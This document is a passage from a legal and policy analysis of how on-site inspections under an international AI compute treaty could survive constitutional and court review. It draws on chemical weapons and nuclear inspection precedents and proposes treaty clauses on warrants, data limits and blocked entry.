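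Even at the gates, the inspectors may not search people or private cars leaving the site. Rotunda thought this loophole could make the inspections harder to defend in court as well as less useful. He relied on *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia law requiring candidates for state office to pass a drug test. Candidates could choose the test date within a 30-day period, so most drug users could stop in time to pass. A data centre operator could likewise argue that an inspection is too easy to evade if inspectors watch for lorries full of chips while the developer sends its model out through a cable. But *Chandler* is only a partial match, because Georgia had no evidence that its candidates were taking drugs, whereas a government that requests a challenge inspection has to describe its concern about a particular site.

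### Managed access and the constitutional clause

Once inside, the inspectors negotiate over what they may see under the rules on managed access. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, or let the inspectors choose a limited number of buildings to visit. It may limit the analysis of a chemical sample to whether listed chemicals are present. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the item is unrelated to the suspected breach. The inspectors must use the least intrusive methods that will work, and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

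These rules are fairly close to European proportionality, and most of them would suit a data centre. The exception is the rule that allows the state to log off computer systems and turn off devices that display data. Computers are usually incidental to the inspection of a chemical plant, but in a data centre they are what the inspectors came to examine.

Britain tested managed access at its own government sites. In Tucker's record of the lessons, a British official reported that staff who prepared carefully could give inspectors at least some access to any building, however sensitive. The staff at these sites wanted the trials to work, so the results offer little evidence of how an unwilling company would behave.

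American officials had expected constitutional problems while the treaty was still a draft. A study for the Defense Nuclear Agency (1991) warned of "unprecedented legal difficulties" and suggested that the United States might have to change parts of its negotiating position. In *Back to the Future and Up to the Sky*, Koplow (1991) similarly urged negotiators working on surveillance flights under the planned Open Skies treaty to keep in mind that courts would later review the text.

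Paragraph 41 of Part X of the final convention's Verification Annex requires a state under challenge inspection to allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account its constitutional obligations on property rights and on searches and seizures. The state may not use this clause to conceal a breach. If its constitution prevents full access, it must still try to settle the concern in another way.

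In *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), a senior Justice Department official told a Senate subcommittee that the Chemical Weapons Convention did not conflict with the Constitution. The official said that if inspectors could not lawfully search a site, the inspection would not go ahead and the United States would still be complying with the convention.

Rotunda was not reassured by paragraph 41, because it covers only challenge inspections and only a government can invoke it. Inspectors would also have to look inside a facility to tell whether a constitutional objection is honest. Because the convention does not allow reservations to its articles, a country cannot join and exempt itself from an article that conflicts with its constitution.

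Owners can rely on the Fourth Amendment directly in an American court, so his complaint that they cannot invoke the clause matters less than it seems. The clause is there to protect the government from other states' complaints. The lack of a similar clause for routine inspections is more serious, because if a judge blocked one, the United States might be in breach with no excuse. But that is unlikely to happen often, since administrative warrants work best for routine visits to declared sites.

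The clause lets each country follow its own law. Australia's implementing act (Australian Government, 2014) provides for warrants, including by telephone. Under Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996, a minister rather than a judge authorises the inspection.

### The American warrant procedure

The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. The last condition required the President to certify that officials would get a warrant whenever an owner refused consent. They would need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection. Congress put both rules into the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998.

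Under OpenJurist's *22 USC 6725*, officials must first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials give a judge a sworn statement covering the purpose of the inspection, the areas and documents involved, the dates, and how the OPCW chose the site. For Schedule 3 plants and many other chemical factories, the choice must be random, weighted by geography and by what the OPCW knows about each site. Most plants can receive no more than two routine inspections a year. If the statement is complete, the judge must "promptly issue" the warrant.

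This is a good example of the neutral inspection plan that *Barlow's* requires, but it gives the owner little chance to contest the inspection. The judge hears only the government's side unless the government asks otherwise, whereas the motel owners in *Patel* won the right to object before they had to comply.

For a challenge inspection, officials must show probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. The judge also sees the foreign government's evidence or reasons for requesting the inspection. This is stricter than the Justice Department had thought necessary in 1996. Its official considered chemical makers closely regulated because they already had to follow environmental laws, and he expected administrative warrants to be enough for a challenge inspection at a declared plant. He thought officials might need criminal warrants only for undeclared sites. Rotunda disputed that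 chemical makers were closely regulated, noting that a soap factory or a private garage is not, and that in 1986 the Supreme Court had recognised Dow Chemical's right to privacy inside its buildings.

Because of this caution, a challenge inspection may fail in the cases diplomats designed it for. A government requests one when it suspects a breach but cannot prove it. If an American owner refuses, the inspectors can enter only if the evidence is already strong enough for a police search. That evidence may come from a spy or a satellite, and the foreign government may not want to show it to an American judge. The United States would still be complying with the treaty, as the Justice Department said, but the other government would not find out what was in the building.

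In the data centre example, the fourteen weeks of power readings might just support a criminal warrant if failing to report a large training run were a crime. But the operator regularly reports these readings to an American agency, so a foreign government would not have them unless the treaty required the agency to share them.

The 1998 law also lets the President refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, although the convention gives no state a general right to do so. It bars inspectors from sending samples to a laboratory abroad. Amy Smithson, an arms control analyst, warned in a 1998 report for the Stimson Center that other governments would copy such exemptions and weaken the convention. The United States was slow to pass the law and write the regulations, so inspections of its chemical companies did not begin until 2000.

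Congress also rejected the argument that companies consent to inspections by accepting a government benefit. Under the 1998 law, nobody can be required to waive a constitutional right as a condition of a federal contract or any other federal benefit, for any purpose connected with the convention. If Congress included the same clause in a compute law, an agency could not rely on the inspection condition in an operator's licence and would need actual consent or a warrant.

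### Nuclear inspections

The IAEA at first focused on nuclear material that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, partly at a site the agency had been visiting. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice, but two hours or less can be enough for a building on a nuclear site they are already visiting.

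The United States did not have to accept these inspections, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises it as one of five nuclear-weapon states. It volunteered, partly to show other countries that the inspections were bearable. Its version of the protocol excludes access to activities of "direct national security significance" and to places and information associated with them. It signed in 1998, but the protocol did not take effect until January 2009.

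The 2006 implementing law works much like the one for chemical weapons: officials ask for consent and get an administrative warrant if the owner refuses. For visits at two hours' notice or less, the law lets them enter without consent or a warrant, but only as far as the Fourth Amendment allows. Congress thus left the courts to decide when such entry is constitutional. A nuclear site might well count as closely regulated, given the remark about nuclear power in *Dewey*, but a data centre would be less likely to.

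The national security exclusion solves the constitutional problem by keeping inspectors out of the most important sites. This does limited damage in the nuclear case, because everyone already knows that the United States has nuclear weapons. It could do much more harm in a compute treaty, because the same chips can serve military and civilian customers, and a government could bring a data centre within the exclusion by moving some defence work there.

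The Euratom Treaty of 1957, which covers civil nuclear material in the EU, deals with refusals more directly. Under Article 81, inspectors from the European Commission have access at all times to places, data and people connected with the material. If someone opposes an inspection, the Commission applies to the President of the Court of Justice, who must decide within three days. When delay would be dangerous, the Commission can order the inspection itself and ask for the President's approval afterwards. The national authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in.

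Euratom's system is the only one of the three with a judge above the national level and a deadline for the ruling. It suits countries that already accept the Court of Justice's authority. The United States could hardly adopt it unchanged, because under *Reid* an order from an international judge would not excuse American officials from getting a warrant that the Fourth Amendment required. Article 84 also bars Euratom's inspectors from material set aside for defence.

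### The record

The OPCW carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014, according to the American Chemical Society. These included visits to more than 2,000 of the roughly 5,000 industrial sites that governments had declared. The OPCW announced its 3,000th industrial inspection in August 2015 (OPCW, 2015). It planned about 200 industrial visits a year in 2024 and 2025, down from its usual 241.

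These numbers show that a large programme of inspections at private companies can work even where owners have a right to demand a warrant. They are weaker evidence that inspectors would catch a cheat. The American Chemical Society describes routine visits as cooperative events where inspectors check declarations rather than investigate. The chemical industry had also supported the ban from the start, as long as the treaty protected its trade secrets. AI developers might be less willing, because their most valuable secrets are on the machines that inspectors would want to examine.

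No one has published a count of how often American owners have refused a chemical inspection, and no reported court decision appears to concern a warrant under the 1998 law. Owners may never have refused, or judges may have issued warrants that nobody contested. The lack of litigation suggests that the procedure causes little friction, but it does not show that the courts have approved it. They have not had to choose between Koplow and Carnahan.

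The best-known American case under the convention, *Bond v. United States* (2014), concerned a criminal prosecution rather than an inspection. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, had spread toxic chemicals on the car, letterbox and door of a former friend who was having a child by Bond's husband. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond under the criminal part of the 1998 law, but the Supreme Court overturned her conviction because Congress had not made clear that the law covered a local assault. The majority avoided deciding whether a treaty can give Congress powers it would otherwise lack. After this ruling, anyone drafting a compute law should state exactly whom it covers, even if the law implements a treaty.

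No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the convention's 29 years, though the OPCW still lists them among the contingencies for which it trains staff. Yet by 2002, as Tucker records, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States should have requested one in 2018 instead of launching missiles. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (November 2026), Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine and asked the OPCW to identify those responsible.

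Governments have not used the procedure even against countries that lack a warrant rule like the American one, so the rule does not explain why the procedure has gone unused. Tucker suggests that governments want to protect their intelligence sources and fear that the accused state will demand an inspection in return. Several countries have held practice inspections, but most used teams of about ten people, and a real visit to a large complex might need many more. So nobody knows whether paragraph 41 would satisfy a government whose inspectors an American judge had turned away, or whether managed access would work against a company determined to hide something.

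A lack of money can also stop inspections. Al-Ahed News' *Iran's Araghchi Slams US for Undermining Global Chemical Weapons Watchdog*, a partisan account that relays a Reuters report, puts the OPCW's shortfall this year at about a quarter of its €83 million budget, mainly because the United States had paid only a fifth of its contribution by October. The OPCW's director-general warned that it might have to suspend some operations in December.

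States have openly refused IAEA inspections. In 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In January 2020 the agency asked to visit two places in Iran under the Additional Protocol. Iran kept inspectors out until after the IAEA's board passed a resolution in June, and they had visited both places by the end of September. The samples they took still contained particles of processed uranium, but an AI training run that ended in January would probably have left much less to find.

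## How a compute treaty could define inspection powers that survive review

The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves entry to national authorities and excuses a government whose constitution prevents full access. Researchers who have drafted AI treaties want faster access and have mostly not addressed the role of courts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections. They assessed only the technical feasibility of these methods and did not consider whether a court would allow the inspectors to enter.

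### The existing drafts

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full treaty text published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the licence threshold in the example. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors, cameras and sensors would continuously monitor how the chips were used. If the monitoring did not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

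The United States and China would at first be the only members of the council that approves challenge inspections. Approval would have to be unanimous, so either country could veto an inspection on its own soil. Once the council approved an inspection, the host country would have to provide access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. An earlier version of the treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, required only a majority of a 15-member council.

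The MIRI text addresses US constitutional law twice. The commentary suggests that the government could use its power to take property, with compensation, to move chips into monitored sites. A footnote says that no court has settled whether automatic secrecy for nuclear research violates the First Amendment. Neither the articles nor the commentary discusses warrants or review by national courts. The commentary cites the 1998 American law on chemical weapons as a precedent for regulating private companies, but does not mention that law's warrant procedure.

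If a judge refused a warrant, the US government could break the treaty even though it had agreed to the inspection. The treaty lets countries respond to suspected violations with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force.

MIRI has not changed this part since, and its *Summary* (2026) condenses the same text. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) does propose international search warrants, perhaps approved by an international judge whose appointment the host country has accepted. Scher hopes this would prevent both lax self-policing and overreach by foreign officials. But under *Reid*, an international judge could not replace the American judge the Fourth Amendment requires.

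Baker and colleagues list verification methods but do not draft a treaty. Their six layers of verification are the three technical routes, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, and they think each could verify compliance alone if fully developed. This redundancy would help in court, because a judge who forbids a cable tap may still allow a power meter. Their safeguards against abuse include technology that keeps data confidential and a rule that several parties must approve any enforcement action. These would make an inspection look more reasonable to a judge, but would not take the place of a warrant.

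A treaty could keep most of these technical ideas and add eight clauses to deal with the legal challenges.

### Declared sites and licence conditions

Each country would declare its large data centres and license their operators. The licence would require a register of chips, numbered seals on the racks, and a copy of the usage logs, updated hourly, on a sealed drive at the site. The register could follow the MIRI text, which sets an update every 90 days and 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips. Seals are a proven tool, and Scher and colleagues cite an IAEA figure of more than 23,000 at nuclear facilities. A seal shows whether someone has opened a rack without recording anything about the people in the room.

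This clause counters the argument that an operator had no reason to expect inspectors. It would be much harder to defend if it covered every site with more than 16 chips, because the hospital group would then need its own licence, as would many universities. A site that can perform 10²⁶ operations in six months needs about 16,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, which is a thousand times the MIRI limit. The treaty could require licences for sites of that size and only registration for smaller ones, which inspectors could enter if they had specific grounds for suspicion.

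The higher limit would help cheats who spread their chips over many small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the relevant sites get smaller. Satellites can reliably find a data centre above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) but may miss smaller ones, so the lower limit is harder to enforce as well as harder to defend in court.

### Purpose, scope and frequency

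Inspectors would visit only to check compliance with the training limits and the licence. They could not pass their findings to tax or immigration officials. The treaty would list what they may examine and allow two routine visits a year, plus extra visits after published triggers such as weeks of unexplained full load. These limits are meant to satisfy the third condition in *Burger* and avoid the unlimited discretion that caused the Italian tax inspections to fail review.

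The MIRI text caps challenge inspections per country but not per site, so one company could face all 20. A second cap of perhaps three a year at any site, unless new evidence appears, would make it harder to use inspections to harass a company.

The treaty's training limits also need to withstand legal challenge. Under the MIRI text, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the training thresholds immediately, for up to 30 days, if delay posed a security risk. An American operator could object that Congress never gave an international official the power to make the operator's business unlawful with immediate effect. A change should therefore bind operators only after their national regulator adopts it, under a fast procedure in the implementing law.

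### Warrants with a deadline

Before each inspection, the host government would obtain whatever authorisation its own law requires. In the United States this would mean a warrant unless the operator consented, while in Britain a minister's signature might be enough. The decision on authorisation would be due within five working days for a routine visit and within 12 hours for a challenge inspection.

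This clause answers the objection in *Reid* that a treaty cannot remove constitutional rights. A missed deadline must not lead to automatic approval, since a warrant that no judge has considered protects nobody. A judge who needed more time could take it, and the government would have to explain the delay to the other countries.

A compute law could require a criminal warrant for challenge inspections at undeclared sites, as the 1998 chemical weapons law does. At licensed sites, it could accept an administrative warrant based on specific evidence that someone has broken the licence, although no court has tested that approach.

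Officials should get a warrant in secret before a challenge inspection, whereas the chemical weapons law requires them to ask for consent first. The warrant would let inspectors count the chips and secure the logs immediately. The operator and its customers would then have 72 hours to object before anyone read the logs. This would give them the prior review that the hotel owners won in *Patel* without giving them a chance to delete anything first.

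### Data that inspectors may take

Inspectors could take away the chip count, serial numbers, power readings and each customer's total use of the machines, but code, training data, model weights and patient records would stay in the building. Much of the information they would take already exists. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that cloud providers record chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing and other commercial reasons.

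Existing proposals are less careful with model weights than with data. The MIRI text forbids inspectors to remove data from a training site, but requires copies of the model, including the finished one, to go to the technical body on request. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, want monitoring software on chips to leave training data alone, but would let it collect snapshots of the weights. For most developers, the weights are a secret at least as valuable as the training data.

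Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which inspectors verify enough of a data centre's declared work to show that too little computing is left over for a forbidden run. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the declared jobs on machines that both sides trust and check that the results match.

In the example, 30,000 chips running for fourteen weeks supply about 70.6 million chip-hours. Suppose the checks confirm that the developer used 50 million of them to serve users. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, the chips could have performed only about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in the remaining 20.6 million chip-hours, less than a third of the reporting threshold. The inspectors could report that result and take nothing else.

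The clause answers the European challenge that the intrusion is disproportionate and, in part, the customer's claim that its files are private. A rerun would still use the developer's code, so it would need the developer's consent or a warrant, though an innocent developer would have a strong reason to agree. Securing trusted machines is a bigger problem. Scher and Thiergart call a computing facility that rival governments both trust "a tall order", and Ansari finds that the tools treaties need most are the least mature. Meters built into chips, for example, could take up to four years to develop and another four to spread widely. The treaty should therefore define the facts that inspectors may establish and let countries approve new tools later.

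### Customers and trade secrets

Every customer whose logs the inspectors had sealed would receive notice and could object in its own name. Hospitals and law firms would also get storage not shared with other customers, which in the example would have kept patient records off the equipment the developer uses. The treaty itself would have to grant customers a hearing, because under *O'Bannon* they may have no constitutional right to one.

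The MIRI rule on switching off unverified chips should also limit each order to the section under suspicion and require a court to review it within days. Otherwise the hospital group could lose the machines that read its scans because of something the developer did.

The hardest conflict is over who receives the results. Under the MIRI text, challenge inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the treaty, but the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. An American developer could reasonably fear that its methods would reach Chinese intelligence, and a Chinese developer would have the same fear about American intelligence. If the American government had promised confidentiality, the American developer might also have a claim for compensation under *Monsanto*.

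The raw material could instead stay in a locked room at the data centre. Inspectors acceptable to both governments could study it there and send out only agreed findings. This would give each government less certainty than having its own copy, and both governments' intelligence agencies would probably resist it.

### Inspectors' status and liability

A treaty could limit inspectors to establishing facts and leave decisions to the national agency. The MIRI text gives inspectors more power by requiring both an American and a Chinese inspector to approve in writing any training run above 10²² operations. A Chinese official could therefore stop an American company's work, and an American court would have trouble reviewing the refusal. Leaving the decision to the national agency answers the objection that the treaty transfers sovereignty, and lets the company sue that agency.

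The MIRI text also lets officials from a treaty country search people and vehicles leaving a suspected site. That closes a gap in the chemical weapons rules, but a foreign official's search of an employee's bag in Ohio would be open to a Fourth Amendment claim. The host country's officers should carry out exit searches under the warrant, and should stop only vehicles and containers large enough to hold a server, although this would not prevent someone from carrying out a small drive. The 1987 missile treaty set a similar size limit by letting inspectors weigh only vehicles big enough to carry a missile.

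Inspectors would have immunity for their official acts but not for stealing or leaking secrets. The host government would compensate the company for any theft or leak and recover the money from a fund that all the countries pay into. This extends the NATO arrangement that Carnahan recommended and answers the complaint that a thief could fly home. But a stolen frontier model might be worth more than the fund, which is another reason to keep inspectors away from the weights.

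### Passing the law first

The treaty would bind a country only after its legislature had passed a law creating the inspection powers and the means of challenging them. That law would answer an operator's claim that nobody authorised the visit. Requiring it first would also avoid a delay like the three-year wait for the first inspections of American chemical companies. The MIRI text gives countries 120 days after it takes effect to find their chips and move them to declared sites. It requires them to pass laws to punish forbidden research, but has no similar clause on powers of entry.

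A slow legislature could hold up everyone else. As an incentive, Belfield suggests that only countries with a certified system of domestic regulation be allowed to import advanced chips. That would put pressure on most governments, though less on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. In the meantime, countries could voluntarily declare their large sites, as MIRI suggests for the early stages of an agreement. They could also invite inspectors to visit.

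### When a court blocks entry

A government whose court refused entry would not be in breach if it had applied honestly and on time, but it would have four duties:

1. Report the ruling and its reasons within 36 hours, apart from anything the court has kept secret.
2. Appeal, or apply again for a narrower inspection.
3. Keep the evidence sealed for as long as its courts allow.
4. Offer the other countries another way to settle the concern within five days.

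The deadlines come from MIRI's dispute procedure. The clause addresses the objection that a constitution is just an excuse for hiding a violation. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could presume a country guilty if it refused to cooperate with inspectors, as has happened in nuclear inspections. That presumption makes sense when a government refuses to let inspectors in, but it would be unfair, and possibly dangerous, when a judge has found the evidence for an inspection too weak.

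Under the fourth duty, the government could make the operator limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart think slower connections could prevent chips in different groups from training a large model together while still letting them answer users' questions. Modest changes to existing equipment would probably be enough, and nobody would have to read any code. The operator could still challenge the order as unauthorised or as a taking of property, but its argument that the order was a search would be weak.

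### A challenge inspection hour by hour

Suppose the treaty is in force and the data centre in the example is in the United States. The treaty requires the American agency to share its power readings, and the council approves a challenge inspection because the data centre ran at full load for fourteen weeks. The times in this example are assumptions.

| Hour | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The council informs a few American officials, who do not tell the operator |
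| 6 | The officials apply to a judge in secret, and the inspectors set off |
| 18 | The judge issues the warrant as the inspectors reach the gate |
| 18.5 | The inspectors enter the machine halls and secure the logs |
| 31 | Ten inspectors finish checking the developer's 3,750 servers |
| 90.5 | The inspectors open the logs, unless a judge has stopped them |

The inspectors get in well within the 24 hours that MIRI would allow. The judge takes 12 of those hours, but the operator knows about the inspection for only half an hour before the inspectors reach the machines. If officials had asked for consent first and the operator had refused, it would have had 12 and a half hours to hide evidence. The 24 hours' notice that the agency gave in the original example would have allowed even more time.

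The next table compares these three warning times. It assumes a trillion-parameter model that takes up two terabytes, which the developer can send out at 10 gigabits a second. It also assumes that each server holds eight chips and that ten crews each need half an hour to remove a server.

| Way to hide evidence | Time needed | With 30 minutes' warning | With 12.5 hours' warning | With 24 hours' warning |
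|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | 5 minutes | Done | Done | Done |
| Copy the model elsewhere | 27 minutes | Just done | Done | Done |
| Delete the operator's logs | 1 hour | Half done | Done | Done |
| Remove the developer's chips | 188 hours | 80 chips gone | 2,000 gone | 3,840 gone |

Inspectors therefore lose little surprise by needing a warrant, provided they get it before the visit and keep it secret. The licence conditions deal with two of the remaining risks, because the sealed drive preserves the logs and the register reveals any missing chips. Nothing in the design reliably stops the developer from sending the model elsewhere, so inspectors might prove that a forbidden run took place but fail to recover the model it produced.

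An undeclared site would have no sealed drive or register, so the operator could destroy much of the evidence in half an hour. The inspectors would still see racks and cooling equipment, which are hard to mistake for anything else. A government behind the run could also warn the operator at hour 0, and no warrant procedure can prevent that.

The delay matters more when the training limit is lower. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, the developer's chips need about three months to reach it, and an extra day adds only about 1 per cent to that time. At MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, the same chips could complete a forbidden run in about 23 hours, or a little over nine hours on MIRI's own assumptions about their speed. A developer could start after the council's decision and finish before the inspectors arrived, even if no court were involved. Only continuous monitoring could catch such a run, so the main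 legal dispute at that limit would be about sensors rather than warrants.

### Countries with strong and weak courts

An American judge can block an inspection that the American government has promised to allow, while a Chinese operator has little prospect of stopping one that its government wants. China could therefore complain that it was giving more reliable access than it received. American negotiators would worry that a government that controls its courts could have them block an inspection whenever it needed to.

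It would be more practical for the treaty to treat every blocked inspection alike, whoever blocked it, than to excuse only the rulings of independent courts. Neither country would let foreigners judge its judiciary. The country that requested the inspection could then choose another site, and that visit would not count towards the annual cap. If American judges refused two of 20 requests, China would get two more. A replacement visit would not help if the evidence existed only at the first site, but the rule would give both countries a reason to avoid refusals.

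An international judge of the kind Scher proposes could also review each request before it reached the national authorities. This might be the only independent check on the inspection for a Chinese company, while an American company would also have its own courts. The review would have to take less than about five hours to keep the inspection in the example within MIRI's 24-hour limit.

American companies would still have more ways to resist inspection than companies elsewhere. The treaty could reduce this inequality by giving every owner basic rights, such as a written reason for the visit, a list of anything the inspectors sealed, and compensation for leaks.

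### Secret evidence and secret sites

If the treaty required everyone to share power readings and chip registers routinely, countries would need to show foreign judges less of their intelligence. A country could then base a warrant request on these records, which a judge can read and an operator can later dispute, even if intelligence had first drawn attention to the site. A hidden data centre would have no such records, so a country would sometimes have to choose between protecting its intelligence source and getting a warrant.

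Military data centres raise fewer constitutional problems because the government owns them and can consent to a visit, but it may still refuse to let foreign inspectors see the work. The MIRI text would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, which is better than the complete exclusion in the American nuclear agreement. The treaty should apply the exception to individual rooms, so that a small defence contract cannot shield a whole building. It should also require each protected room to have its own power meter, so that other countries would at least know whether the room was using enough electricity for a large training run.
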